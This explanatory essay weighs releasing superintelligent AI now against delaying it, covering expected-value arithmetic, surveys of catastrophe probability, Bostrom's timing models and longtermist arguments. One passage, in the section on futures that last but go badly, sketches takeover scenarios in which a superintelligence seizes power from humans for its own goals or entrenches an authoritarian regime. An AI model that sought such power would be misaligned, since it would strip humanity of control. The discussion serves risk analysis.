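# Whether large-scale outcomes outweigh everyday improvements in judging superintelligent AI

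## What is being compared when release is weighed against delay

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Companies that hope to build it, and governments that may regulate them, already face the same choice with each more capable system: put it into use now (release), or postpone its training or use (delay). Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Much of the argument is about how to weigh small gains for very many people against effects on the whole of civilisation.

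Suppose a future system has some chance of saving a billion people an hour a week, some chance of ending heart disease, and some chance of causing human extinction, which would cut both benefits short.

These effects differ in how many people they reach, how much they change each life, and how long they last. Saving an hour a week gives each of a billion people 52 hours a year, a little over two days. A cure for heart disease reaches far fewer people in any one year, but someone who lives to 78 instead of dying at 68 gains ten years, which would take nearly 1,700 years to accumulate at an hour a week. Extinction reaches everyone and takes the rest of each person's life. The time saving lasts as long as people use the system, and a cure also helps people not yet born, but only extinction can never be reversed. Because "large" can refer to any of these differences, an argument can go wrong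 if it switches between these meanings.

An everyday improvement is a small gain in one person's life, such as saved time, convenience, better advice or a slightly higher income. A large-scale outcome changes the survival, lifespan, wealth or long-run course of humanity as a whole. Ending heart disease and human extinction are both large-scale outcomes, although the first is a benefit and the second a harm. The worst large-scale outcome is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the potential value of humanity's future.

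The ranking is the claim that large-scale outcomes outweigh everyday improvements when comparing release with delay. Someone who accepts it can still think a billion saved hours is a very good thing. The ranking covers benefits as well as harms, so it does not by itself favour delay. Someone who accepts it may want release tomorrow because the end of most disease is also a large-scale outcome. Many researchers see both large potential benefits and large potential harms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

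### What waiting costs and what it may save

Suppose a company holds the system back for one year. A woman of thirty who would have saved an hour a week starts saving it at thirty-one. The delay postpones her benefit, so she loses the first 52 hours but gets the rest. A man who dies of a heart attack in the eighth month forfeits everything the system would have brought him, including the saved hours and the ten extra years he might have had. Any delay forfeits benefits in this way because people keep dying while they wait, about 170,000 a day according to the figure the philosopher Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

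Delay can postpone a benefit for humanity as a whole but deny it to some individuals. If a cure for heart disease arrives a year late, people who die of the disease during that year never receive it.

These harms must be weighed against the permanent loss that a delay may avert. A year's delay lowers the probability that the system causes extinction only if researchers use the time to make it safer. If nobody learns anything about safety that year, the same hours and lives are lost and the system is just as dangerous.

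### Putting the effects on one scale

Expected value lets us compare a possible loss with a certain gain. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For instance, a 1% chance of losing 40 years of life is an expected loss of 0.4 years, or about 146 days.

The same calculation works for the three effects, with some invented numbers. Extinction would destroy 332 billion years of life, counting only the 8.3 billion people alive now and giving each 40 more years, Bostrom's round figure for average remaining life. If heart disease kills one person in a thousand during the year of delay, and the cure would have given each victim ten more years, the delay loses 83 million years of life. It also loses the 52 billion hours that would have been saved on chores, or 5.9 million years if each hour is generously treated as an hour added to life. On these numbers,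 the one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.027 percentage points.

Without the saved hours, the break-even point is 0.025. Millions of years of everyday benefit therefore barely change the answer, as someone who accepts the ranking would expect. A different guess about the death toll would change it much more, and so would a system that also cured most other diseases and let people live for centuries. Such an example cannot prove the ranking, because whoever picks the numbers also determines how lopsided the result will be, but it does show which assumptions matter.

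Counting only years of life gives a year in pain the same value as a year in good health. Health economists correct for this with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which weights each year of life by its quality, with a year in full health counting as 1. Ten years with a failing heart, at a weight of 0.6, equal 6 QALYs. Bostrom uses relative quality weights, and in one set of calculations he assumes that life after a successful launch of superintelligence is twice as good as life before it.

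The mortality hazard is the yearly rate at which people die. At a constant hazard of 1/40, 25 people in every 1,000 die in the first year, and the average person lives 40 more years. Bostrom assumes a constant hazard for life before superintelligence, which keeps the mathematics simple. Real hazards rise with age, and because so much of humanity is young, fewer than 1% of people now die in a given year. A hazard of 1/40 therefore exaggerates the number of deaths during a short delay.

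The comparison also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today. Bostrom uses discounting only for a pure preference for sooner over later, because his model already accounts for the risk of dying before the benefit arrives. The rate still matters a good deal, since much of what superintelligence might offer is added centuries of life. Discounting reduces the value of those centuries but leaves the danger of dying soon at nearly full weight.

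Each addition of a good thing often adds less value than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal value. On one common assumption, a rise in income from $2,000 to $4,000 a year is worth as much to a person as a rise from $50,000 to $100,000. Something similar may hold for length of life. A person with one year left might risk a lot to gain ten more, while someone who already expects to live a thousand years might risk very little.

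### Whose years count

The worked example counted only people alive now, which was a moral choice. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective. Philosophers also use the term for a wider range of views, but here it means counting only the interests of people who already exist. The impersonal view also counts the interests of everyone who might exist later, depending on what people choose now.

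The size of the loss from extinction differs greatly between the two views. On the person-affecting view, the loss is the 332 billion years of life in the example, which is enormous but finite, and the people who lose those years would all have died eventually. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes every later generation that will never live. If humanity could otherwise have lasted a long time, the people alive today are a small part of that total.

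How much a delay matters also depends on who is counted. The ten years lost by the man who died in the eighth month matter a lot if we count only people now alive, but if we count all of human history, they are a small loss compared with even a slight improvement in humanity's chance of survival. So two people who accept the ranking and agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to wait.

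### How probable people think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI range from below 0.1% to near certainty. They differ partly because people really disagree, and partly because people are estimating different events, over different periods, with different assumptions about how AI develops.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the newest expert panel to give such probabilities, which answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked AI experts how likely it is that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans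 across cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimates were 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. The rapid scenario is the relevant one for a decision about superintelligence, since the slow scenario has no superintelligence to release in 2030. The institute's threshold for a catastrophe is far below extinction, as 830 million deaths would be enough. Its definition also excludes a case in which an AI takes permanent control and lets people live.

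AI Impacts, a research group, has asked a much larger number of people a different question, about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question sets no date. The group published its latest round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. The survey's organisers think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

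A median of 10% can hide wide disagreement. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that, in the same survey, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

Writers often misreport the median as a probability of extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. One source they cite is an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey, whose question also covered disempowerment. Even the collapse of civilisation would not amount to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live in widely scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that destroyed global institutions would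 still need another mechanism to kill all the survivors.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a far lower bar for "catastrophic", under which a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion would qualify. It reports a study of 272 experts, who answered in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, with business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A million people are about one in 8,300 of those now alive, so a 10% chance of catastrophe in this sense is very different from a 10% chance of extinction.

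Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its opening summary gives the period as "this decade", which would be about four years rather than ten. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports. Scher and colleagues cite two broader estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and in 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave 20% for a catastrophic result.

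Higher figures come from current and former employees of the leading laboratories who agreed to discuss the danger on camera with Palisade Research, a non-profit. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that the group is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented.

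*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much such selection can matter. People attending a public event on the subject at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The gap may partly reflect the slightly different wording and two years of AI progress, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on this topic.

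All these numbers are judgements, not measurements. An actuary who gives a 60-year-old a 1% chance of dying this year is drawing on records of many such deaths, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the familiar 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts one of the proposed mechanisms. He argues that making a working pathogen requires getting sequence, temperature and order exactly right, and that a single misplaced step ruins the result.

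These objections are good reasons to distrust the precision of any single figure. They are weaker reasons to think the true risk is negligible, because a lack of data doesn't support a confident estimate of 0.01% any better than one of 10%. The surveys do show that many people who know the technology cannot rule out a catastrophe, and that their estimates differ by a factor of 25 or more.

Most of that difference seems to be about what will happen rather than what matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from a long-running interview podcast into their premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. One pair they compared was Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger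 is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

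## The case from all future generations

If future people count as much as those alive today, most of the people with a stake in superintelligence may not have been born yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling space. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the estimate seems to call for the fastest possible technological progress.

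Bostrom began with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly ten trillion (10¹³) stars. A very advanced civilisation might draw enough power from each star to run 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives. He converts this to about 10²⁹ lives a second. Dividing by the 3.2 billion seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

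For readers who doubt that a simulated mind could be a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around an average star. He still found that each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He assumed that these lives would be worth living and that each would count in full, however many others there were. On these assumptions, settling the supercluster one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could.

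The conclusion changes once we include the chance that humanity never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically speed up or delay technology by only years or decades. A delay of a few decades would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He argued that utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being should simply try to minimise existential risk. Bostrom coined "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but many writers now use it for the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*.

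### How much delay a percentage point is worth

Suppose humanity's future produces the same value in each of T years and ends on a fixed date. A delay of D years loses D/T of the total value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds, in expectation, a hundredth of the total, so the loss and the gain are equal when D is T/100.

| Length of the future (T) | Delay worth one percentage point of survival | Extra chance of survival that justifies one year's delay |
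|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 years | 1 year | 1 in 100 |

Bostrom's 10 million years corresponds to the top row. In the earlier example, which counted only people now alive, a one-year delay had to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 3,700 to be worthwhile. With a billion years at stake, 1 in a billion is enough. The rule slightly understates how much delay is worth accepting, because waiting loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the break-even delay is T/81.

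A delay has to achieve much more in the bottom rows. If humanity has only a century left, a ten-year delay has to raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points to be worthwhile, and many proposals for delay would not raise it that much. So the ranking, at least in the overwhelming form Bostrom gave it, depends on how long the future is likely to be.

The horizon can be short even if no one knows when humanity will end. If humanity always faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, its expected future is 1,000 years, and raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about ten years of delay. Discounting has a similar effect, since at a rate of 1% a year an endless future is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years, which is the case shown in the bottom row.

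### Arriving sooner and changing course

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Ord explains why speed counts for so little here. He draws humanity's future as a curve whose height is the value humanity produces at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value. Advancing all progress by one year moves the curve a year to the left.

If the end date is fixed, perhaps because the Sun burns out, bringing progress forward by one year removes a year at today's level and adds a year at the final level. The gain is the difference between the two levels, multiplied by the number of years advanced. An advance is therefore worth no more in a billion-year future than in a million-year one, unless the longer future also reaches a higher final level.

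Suppose that humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today, soon rises to 1,000, and stays there until the end of a million years. Reaching the higher level a year sooner gains 999 units, and a year's delay loses the same amount. The whole future is worth about a billion units, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about 10 million, as much as reaching the higher level about 10,000 years sooner.

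This also explains why everyday improvements matter so much less than survival. If an improvement arrives a year late, people lose only the first year of its benefit, as with the saved hour a week. Ord similarly argues that making a scientific discovery now brings a temporary benefit if someone else would have made it later, however long people go on using it.

Progress may also bring human extinction closer. If humanity will invent something that destroys it, reaching every stage a year sooner means dying out a year sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. In the extreme case of a superintelligence that would kill everyone whenever people released it, delaying the release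 by a year would give everyone another year of ordinary life, even if nobody made the system any safer.

The T/100 rule assumes that value accrues evenly over time. Ord suggests that physical limits might instead make the value produced each year grow with the cube of time, as humanity spreads through space. The final years would then be worth four times the average, and a percentage point of survival would justify T/400 years of delay, which is still 2.5 million years if T is a billion. Exponential growth is a much more serious problem for the argument. If value grew by 2% a year until the end, a year's delay would lose about 2% of the future's total value, and a percentage point of survival would justify only six months' delay, however long the future was. Ord doubts that value can keep growing exponentially over such periods, and it is hard to see how it could for a million years, since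 at 2% a year it would double about 29,000 times.

Ord compares survival with a uniform advance, in which every kind of progress moves forward together. Real technologies rarely advance everything equally. Better defensive technology or wiser collective decisions might lower existential risk, and Ord thinks such effects could dominate the long-term value of progress. Someone who wants to release a particular AI system can therefore accept his whole framework and argue that the system would make humanity safer.

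### The argument for strong longtermism

Bostrom's argument assumes a particular moral theory, and its largest numbers depend on settling other galaxies. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to avoid both assumptions. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, roughly the time more than a century away. They defend this view for the most important decisions, such as how a society spends money that isn't restricted to a particular cause. They argue that the best options in these decisions are close to the best for the far future and do much more good there than in the next hundred years.

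They test the claim against insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They use three estimates of the number of future people. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion people a century on Earth for a million years, with no space settlement and no digital minds. The low estimate is 10¹⁸ and the main one is 10²⁴.

| Spending $100 on | Lives, main estimate | Lives, low estimate | Lives, restricted estimate |
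|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligence safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only AI safety beats bednets on all three estimates, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers have counted asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety spending achieves. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe within a century, and that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If both figures are 0.001% instead, $100 spent on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate, fewer than the same money spent on bednets. They consider it unreasonable to set both figures that low, but acknowledge that this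 is contentious.

The larger estimates depend heavily on unlikely but enormous futures. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to it. People also disagree about whether anyone can estimate such chances well enough to act on them, but the restricted estimate avoids the most speculative ones.

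Even that estimate is large enough to support the ranking. In the earlier example, a year's delay lost 89 million years of life, counting the heart disease deaths and the saved hours. If an average life lasts 70 years, that equals about 1.3 million lives. With 10¹⁴ lives still to come, lowering extinction risk by 1 in 80 million would make up for the loss. Making up for the saved hours alone would take a reduction of 1 in 1.2 billion.

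Greaves and MacAskill assume that well-being counts equally whenever it occurs, and concede that even a modest discount rate on future well-being would defeat their argument. Nearly all moral philosophers accept this assumption, but in a survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, only 38% of economists who specialise in discounting did. Bostrom thought his estimate of the waste could survive some discounting. His claim that delay wastes a great deal may survive it, but by the arithmetic above, even a rate of 1% a year reduces his 10 million years to one year.

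It is less clear how much of ordinary life the argument applies to. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive one is true. Even the minimal form plausibly covers a decision to release superintelligence, since that may directly change the probability of extinction, but it probably doesn't cover a decision to release a slightly better scheduling assistant.

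### Futures that last but go badly

Humanity could survive for a billion years and still lose most of the future's potential value. In the forum discussion *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill points out that the value of the future is its average value over time multiplied by its duration. People can therefore increase this value by helping civilisation survive or by making the surviving civilisation better. A 1% improvement in every future year adds as much value as a 1% proportional rise in the chance of survival.

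Most improvements don't make a lasting difference, because later generations undo them or would have made them anyway. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions that tend to continue for a very long time once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, and rule by a superintelligence might be another. Software can copy itself and does not age, so a superintelligence that gained control could keep pursuing the same goals for as long as civilisation lasts.

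They describe two ways this could happen. In one, a superintelligence pursuing its own goals takes power from humans to gain resources and protection from interference. In the other, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses its lead to dominate the world. An AI police force then prevents rebellion, an AI army makes a coup impossible, and the leader eventually hands power to an AI with the same ideology. Trillions of people or digital minds could live under either regime.

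The argument can also appeal to someone who sees no loss if future people never exist, since they may still care whether those who do exist live well or badly. It holds even for a pessimist who thinks the future will contain more suffering than happiness, because a long-lasting civilisation can still be made less bad. It does not hold under the narrower person-affecting view that counts only people already alive.

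It also shows that minimising existential risk is too narrow a goal. Suppose a regime permanently halts moral and political progress and leaves humanity with 60% of the value it could have had. Humanity has kept most of its potential, so this is not an existential catastrophe. In expected value, though, making that outcome certain is as bad as a 40% chance of extinction. A delay that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance of such a regime by three would do more harm than good.

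In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which would leave human institutions very little time to decide who holds power or what rights digital minds should have. To illustrate the pace, he imagines the events of the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. He criticises the common view that everything depends on whether AI systems do what people intend. On that view, humanity either loses control for good or keeps it and uses AI to solve its other problems.

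Some safeguards have to be in place before that acceleration starts. MacAskill's examples include agreements to share power and data centres spread across democratic countries. Waiting could therefore help even without technical progress on safety, if governments used the time to set up these safeguards. It could also do harm if the careful developers waited and an authoritarian government did not.

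### The dangers of waiting

Humanity could also go extinct while it delays superintelligence, through an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that a well-controlled superintelligence might have averted. This is the most serious reply to Bostrom's conclusion because it rests on the same premise, that survival comes first.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) examine the popular idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", which it will either leave safely or not survive. If the danger each year depends only on how advanced technology is, slowing technological progress prolongs this period. For example, if the period lasts 100 years at the normal pace, with a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the total risk is about 10%. At half the pace, it lasts 200 years and the total risk rises to about 18%.

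Releasing superintelligence is different, because much of its risk comes from the release itself. A minefield is dangerous to cross however quickly one does it, but finding the mines first makes the crossing safer. Choosing a sensible release date means balancing this launch risk against the background risk from everything else.

In a simple model, a successful launch ends all other dangers to humanity's survival, a failed one kills everyone, and the only aim is to maximise the chance of success. The launch risk is r and the yearly background risk is b. The benefit of waiting another year is the amount by which researchers reduce r. The harm is b multiplied by (1 − r), the chance that humanity dies out during a year when a launch would have succeeded.

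If researchers cut the launch risk by a tenth each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, each year of waiting removes more risk than it adds until the launch risk falls to about 1%. Waiting longer than that does more harm than good. If the launch risk starts at 20%, humanity should wait about 30 years, which raises its overall chance of success from 80% to about 96%.

Waiting can also be a mistake in this model. If safety research stalls, r stops falling, and each further year of waiting only adds background risk. If the background risk never falls towards zero, humanity will eventually die out, so at some point even a very dangerous launch becomes the better choice. The best launch date also depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war might put its background risk at 1% a year. It would then launch once r fell to about 9%, long before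 the best date for humanity as a whole.

Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that natural causes alone would leave humanity at least another 87,000 years on average. This implies a yearly background risk of little more than 0.001%, so natural disasters provide almost no reason to hurry. They also cite estimates of the risk of an extinction-level pandemic within a century, which range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Even the highest is about 0.02% a year, and if it were the only background risk, it would justify waiting until the launch risk had fallen to about 0.2%. A background risk of 0.1% a year therefore has to include substantial danger from other sources, such as nuclear war or somebody else's AI.

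Another reply is that a future without advanced AI might itself be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived. Curing most disease, protecting the Earth from every natural threat and settling other star systems may all be beyond unaided human ability. Humanity could then survive for a million years and achieve only a tiny part of what was possible.

This argument is a strong objection to never building superintelligence, but a much weaker one to delaying it. If the future lasts a billion years, a century's pause takes up one ten-millionth of it, provided that the pause ends. But a temporary ban might become permanent if institutions become entrenched or the necessary knowledge is lost. If the chance of that is 2%, and a future without superintelligence is worth almost nothing compared with one that has it, the pause must cut the risk of extinction by about two percentage points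 to offset this. People who support a pause on behalf of future generations therefore have good reason to specify how it would end.

### Whether haste secures the benefits

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that never building superintelligence would be a great tragedy. Yudkowsky once wanted to create it as quickly as possible. The two now argue that rushing destroys the benefits people hope for, because a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align with its intended goals would kill everyone, including the patients waiting for its cures. They reject the idea that humanity must take the risk now or lose the benefits for ever.

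Yudkowsky and Soares point to other ways of helping people who are ill today. Researchers can continue to develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines, with help from AI systems that work only on narrow problems. For people who would die before a cure arrived, they recommend preserving the brain, in the hope that later medicine could revive them. They consider this a better bet than a rogue superintelligence, but give no figures for its chance of success.

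Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that haste saves nobody relies on a launch being almost certain to end in catastrophe. If the risk were 10% and a successful launch would end most disease, launching would have a 90% chance of saving today's patients, many of whom would die during a delay. Bostrom (2026), who counts only people now alive, argues that those deaths can justify accepting a high risk of catastrophe. If all future generations count, the case for delay depends much less on Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. With a billion years at stake, a 10% risk is ample reason to wait, as long as waiting would reduce it.

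## The case from people alive today

The case for waiting is much weaker for someone who counts only the 8.3 billion people already alive, all of whom will eventually die unless medicine can stop ageing. Bostrom, who in 2003 put safety far ahead of speed, works out what follows from this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, since a healthy person who refuses to play goes on living. He compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may make sense, but the patient could die in the meantime.

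The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that if nobody builds it, everyone alive today will die too, most of them within a few decades.

In the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, he uses "mundane" for considerations that most educated people would not find outlandish, which rules out topics such as simulated worlds, aliens and infinite ethics. The word does not refer to everyday improvements, and his argument is mostly about a large-scale outcome, the end of death from ageing.

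### Launching now or never

The simplest model in the paper allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

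Life after a successful launch might also be better. Let m₀ and m₁ be the mortality hazards before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. At a constant hazard m, a person lives 1/m more years on average, so the remaining life is worth q/m. Launching is better than never launching if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which means that the risk must satisfy

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

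The first two rows below are Bostrom's own results. The last row applies his formula to a launch that does not lengthen life.

| Years left after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 40 | 0% | 50% | 90% |

Which row applies depends on what superintelligence could do for medicine. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out the hopeful view. Its central idea, as the mathematician Haggstrom summarises it in *Full speed ahead!*, is that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Bostrom cites Amodei's essay when he predicts cures for all diseases and treatments that restore youthful vigour.

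Amodei's forecast does not by itself support 1,400 years. A century of medical progress at the usual pace might not stop ageing, and if it gave people an average of 20 extra years, the acceptable risk would be a third. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because most deaths among healthy 20-year-olds have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too.

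### What everyday improvements justify on their own

Putting other numbers into Bostrom's formula can test the ranking. The figures that follow were calculated this way and are not in the paper.

If superintelligence made everyone's life 5% better without lengthening it, the two hazards would be equal and cancel out, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. If life became 1% better, the limit would be about 1%. Saving an hour every week, counted generously as an extra hour of life, would lengthen life by about 0.6% and justify an extinction risk of about 0.6%. Over 40 years, the saved hours would add up to about 87 days, which is also the expected loss from a 0.6% chance of losing those 40 years.

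A 4.8% chance of killing everyone means nearly 400 million expected deaths. If 10¹⁴ future people also count, each living for 70 years, the hours saved over 40 years for everyone alive today would justify a risk of only about 1 in 3.6 million. Everyday improvements therefore matter far more on the person-affecting view, if nothing larger is at stake.

If superintelligence can also extend life to 1,400 years, making that life 5% better hardly affects the decision, raising the acceptable risk only from 97.1% to 97.3%. Bostrom's result therefore depends mostly on life extension. Longer lives also make everyday improvements more valuable, since a 5% improvement is worth 2 extra years to someone with 40 years left and 70 to someone with 1,400. But those 70 years are still far fewer than the 1,360 gained by living longer.

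### How long to wait

In Bostrom's second model, people can delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer, just as a patient who refuses surgery today can still have it next year. If safety research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, then among 1,000 people with 40 years left on average, about 25 would die during a year of waiting for that reduction.

| Launch risk now | Expected years lost through the 25 deaths | Expected years gained by waiting a year |
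|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17,500 | 69,200 |
| 20% | 28,000 | 28,300 |
| 10% | 31,500 | 14,600 |

In the middle row, each of the 25 people who die loses an 80% chance of living another 1,400 years, for a total loss of 28,000 expected years. The 975 survivors face a launch risk of 18% instead of 20%, which adds 27,300 expected years, and the year of waiting adds nearly 1,000 years of ordinary life. The gain and the loss are almost equal. Waiting is clearly worthwhile when the initial launch risk is 50%, but at 10% the loss is larger than the gain.

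The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let p be the current launch risk and r the speed at which it falls. (Here r is not the launch risk, as it was in the model of humanity's survival.) A fall of 10% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.105. For each person, a year of waiting gains r × p/m₁ years through greater safety, plus the year itself, and loses m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁ years through the chance of dying first. Setting the gain equal to the loss and multiplying by m₁ gives

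r × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p).

It is therefore best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With a hazard of 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after it, and safety improving by 10% a year, this threshold is about 18.6%. Reaching it takes about 8 months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. The waits in the next table are Bostrom's, and the thresholds come from his formula.

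| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress can shorten the wait before launch, because people who wait gain little safety and may die first. Very fast progress can also shorten it, because the system soon becomes safe enough. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

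When only everyday improvements are at stake, being able to wait greatly lowers the acceptable risk. If AI would make life 5% better without lengthening it, people would accept a 4.8% risk if the alternative were never to launch. But if they can wait while safety improves by 10% a year, they should launch only once the risk has fallen to about 0.9%, because postponing the improvement doesn't mean giving it up for ever.

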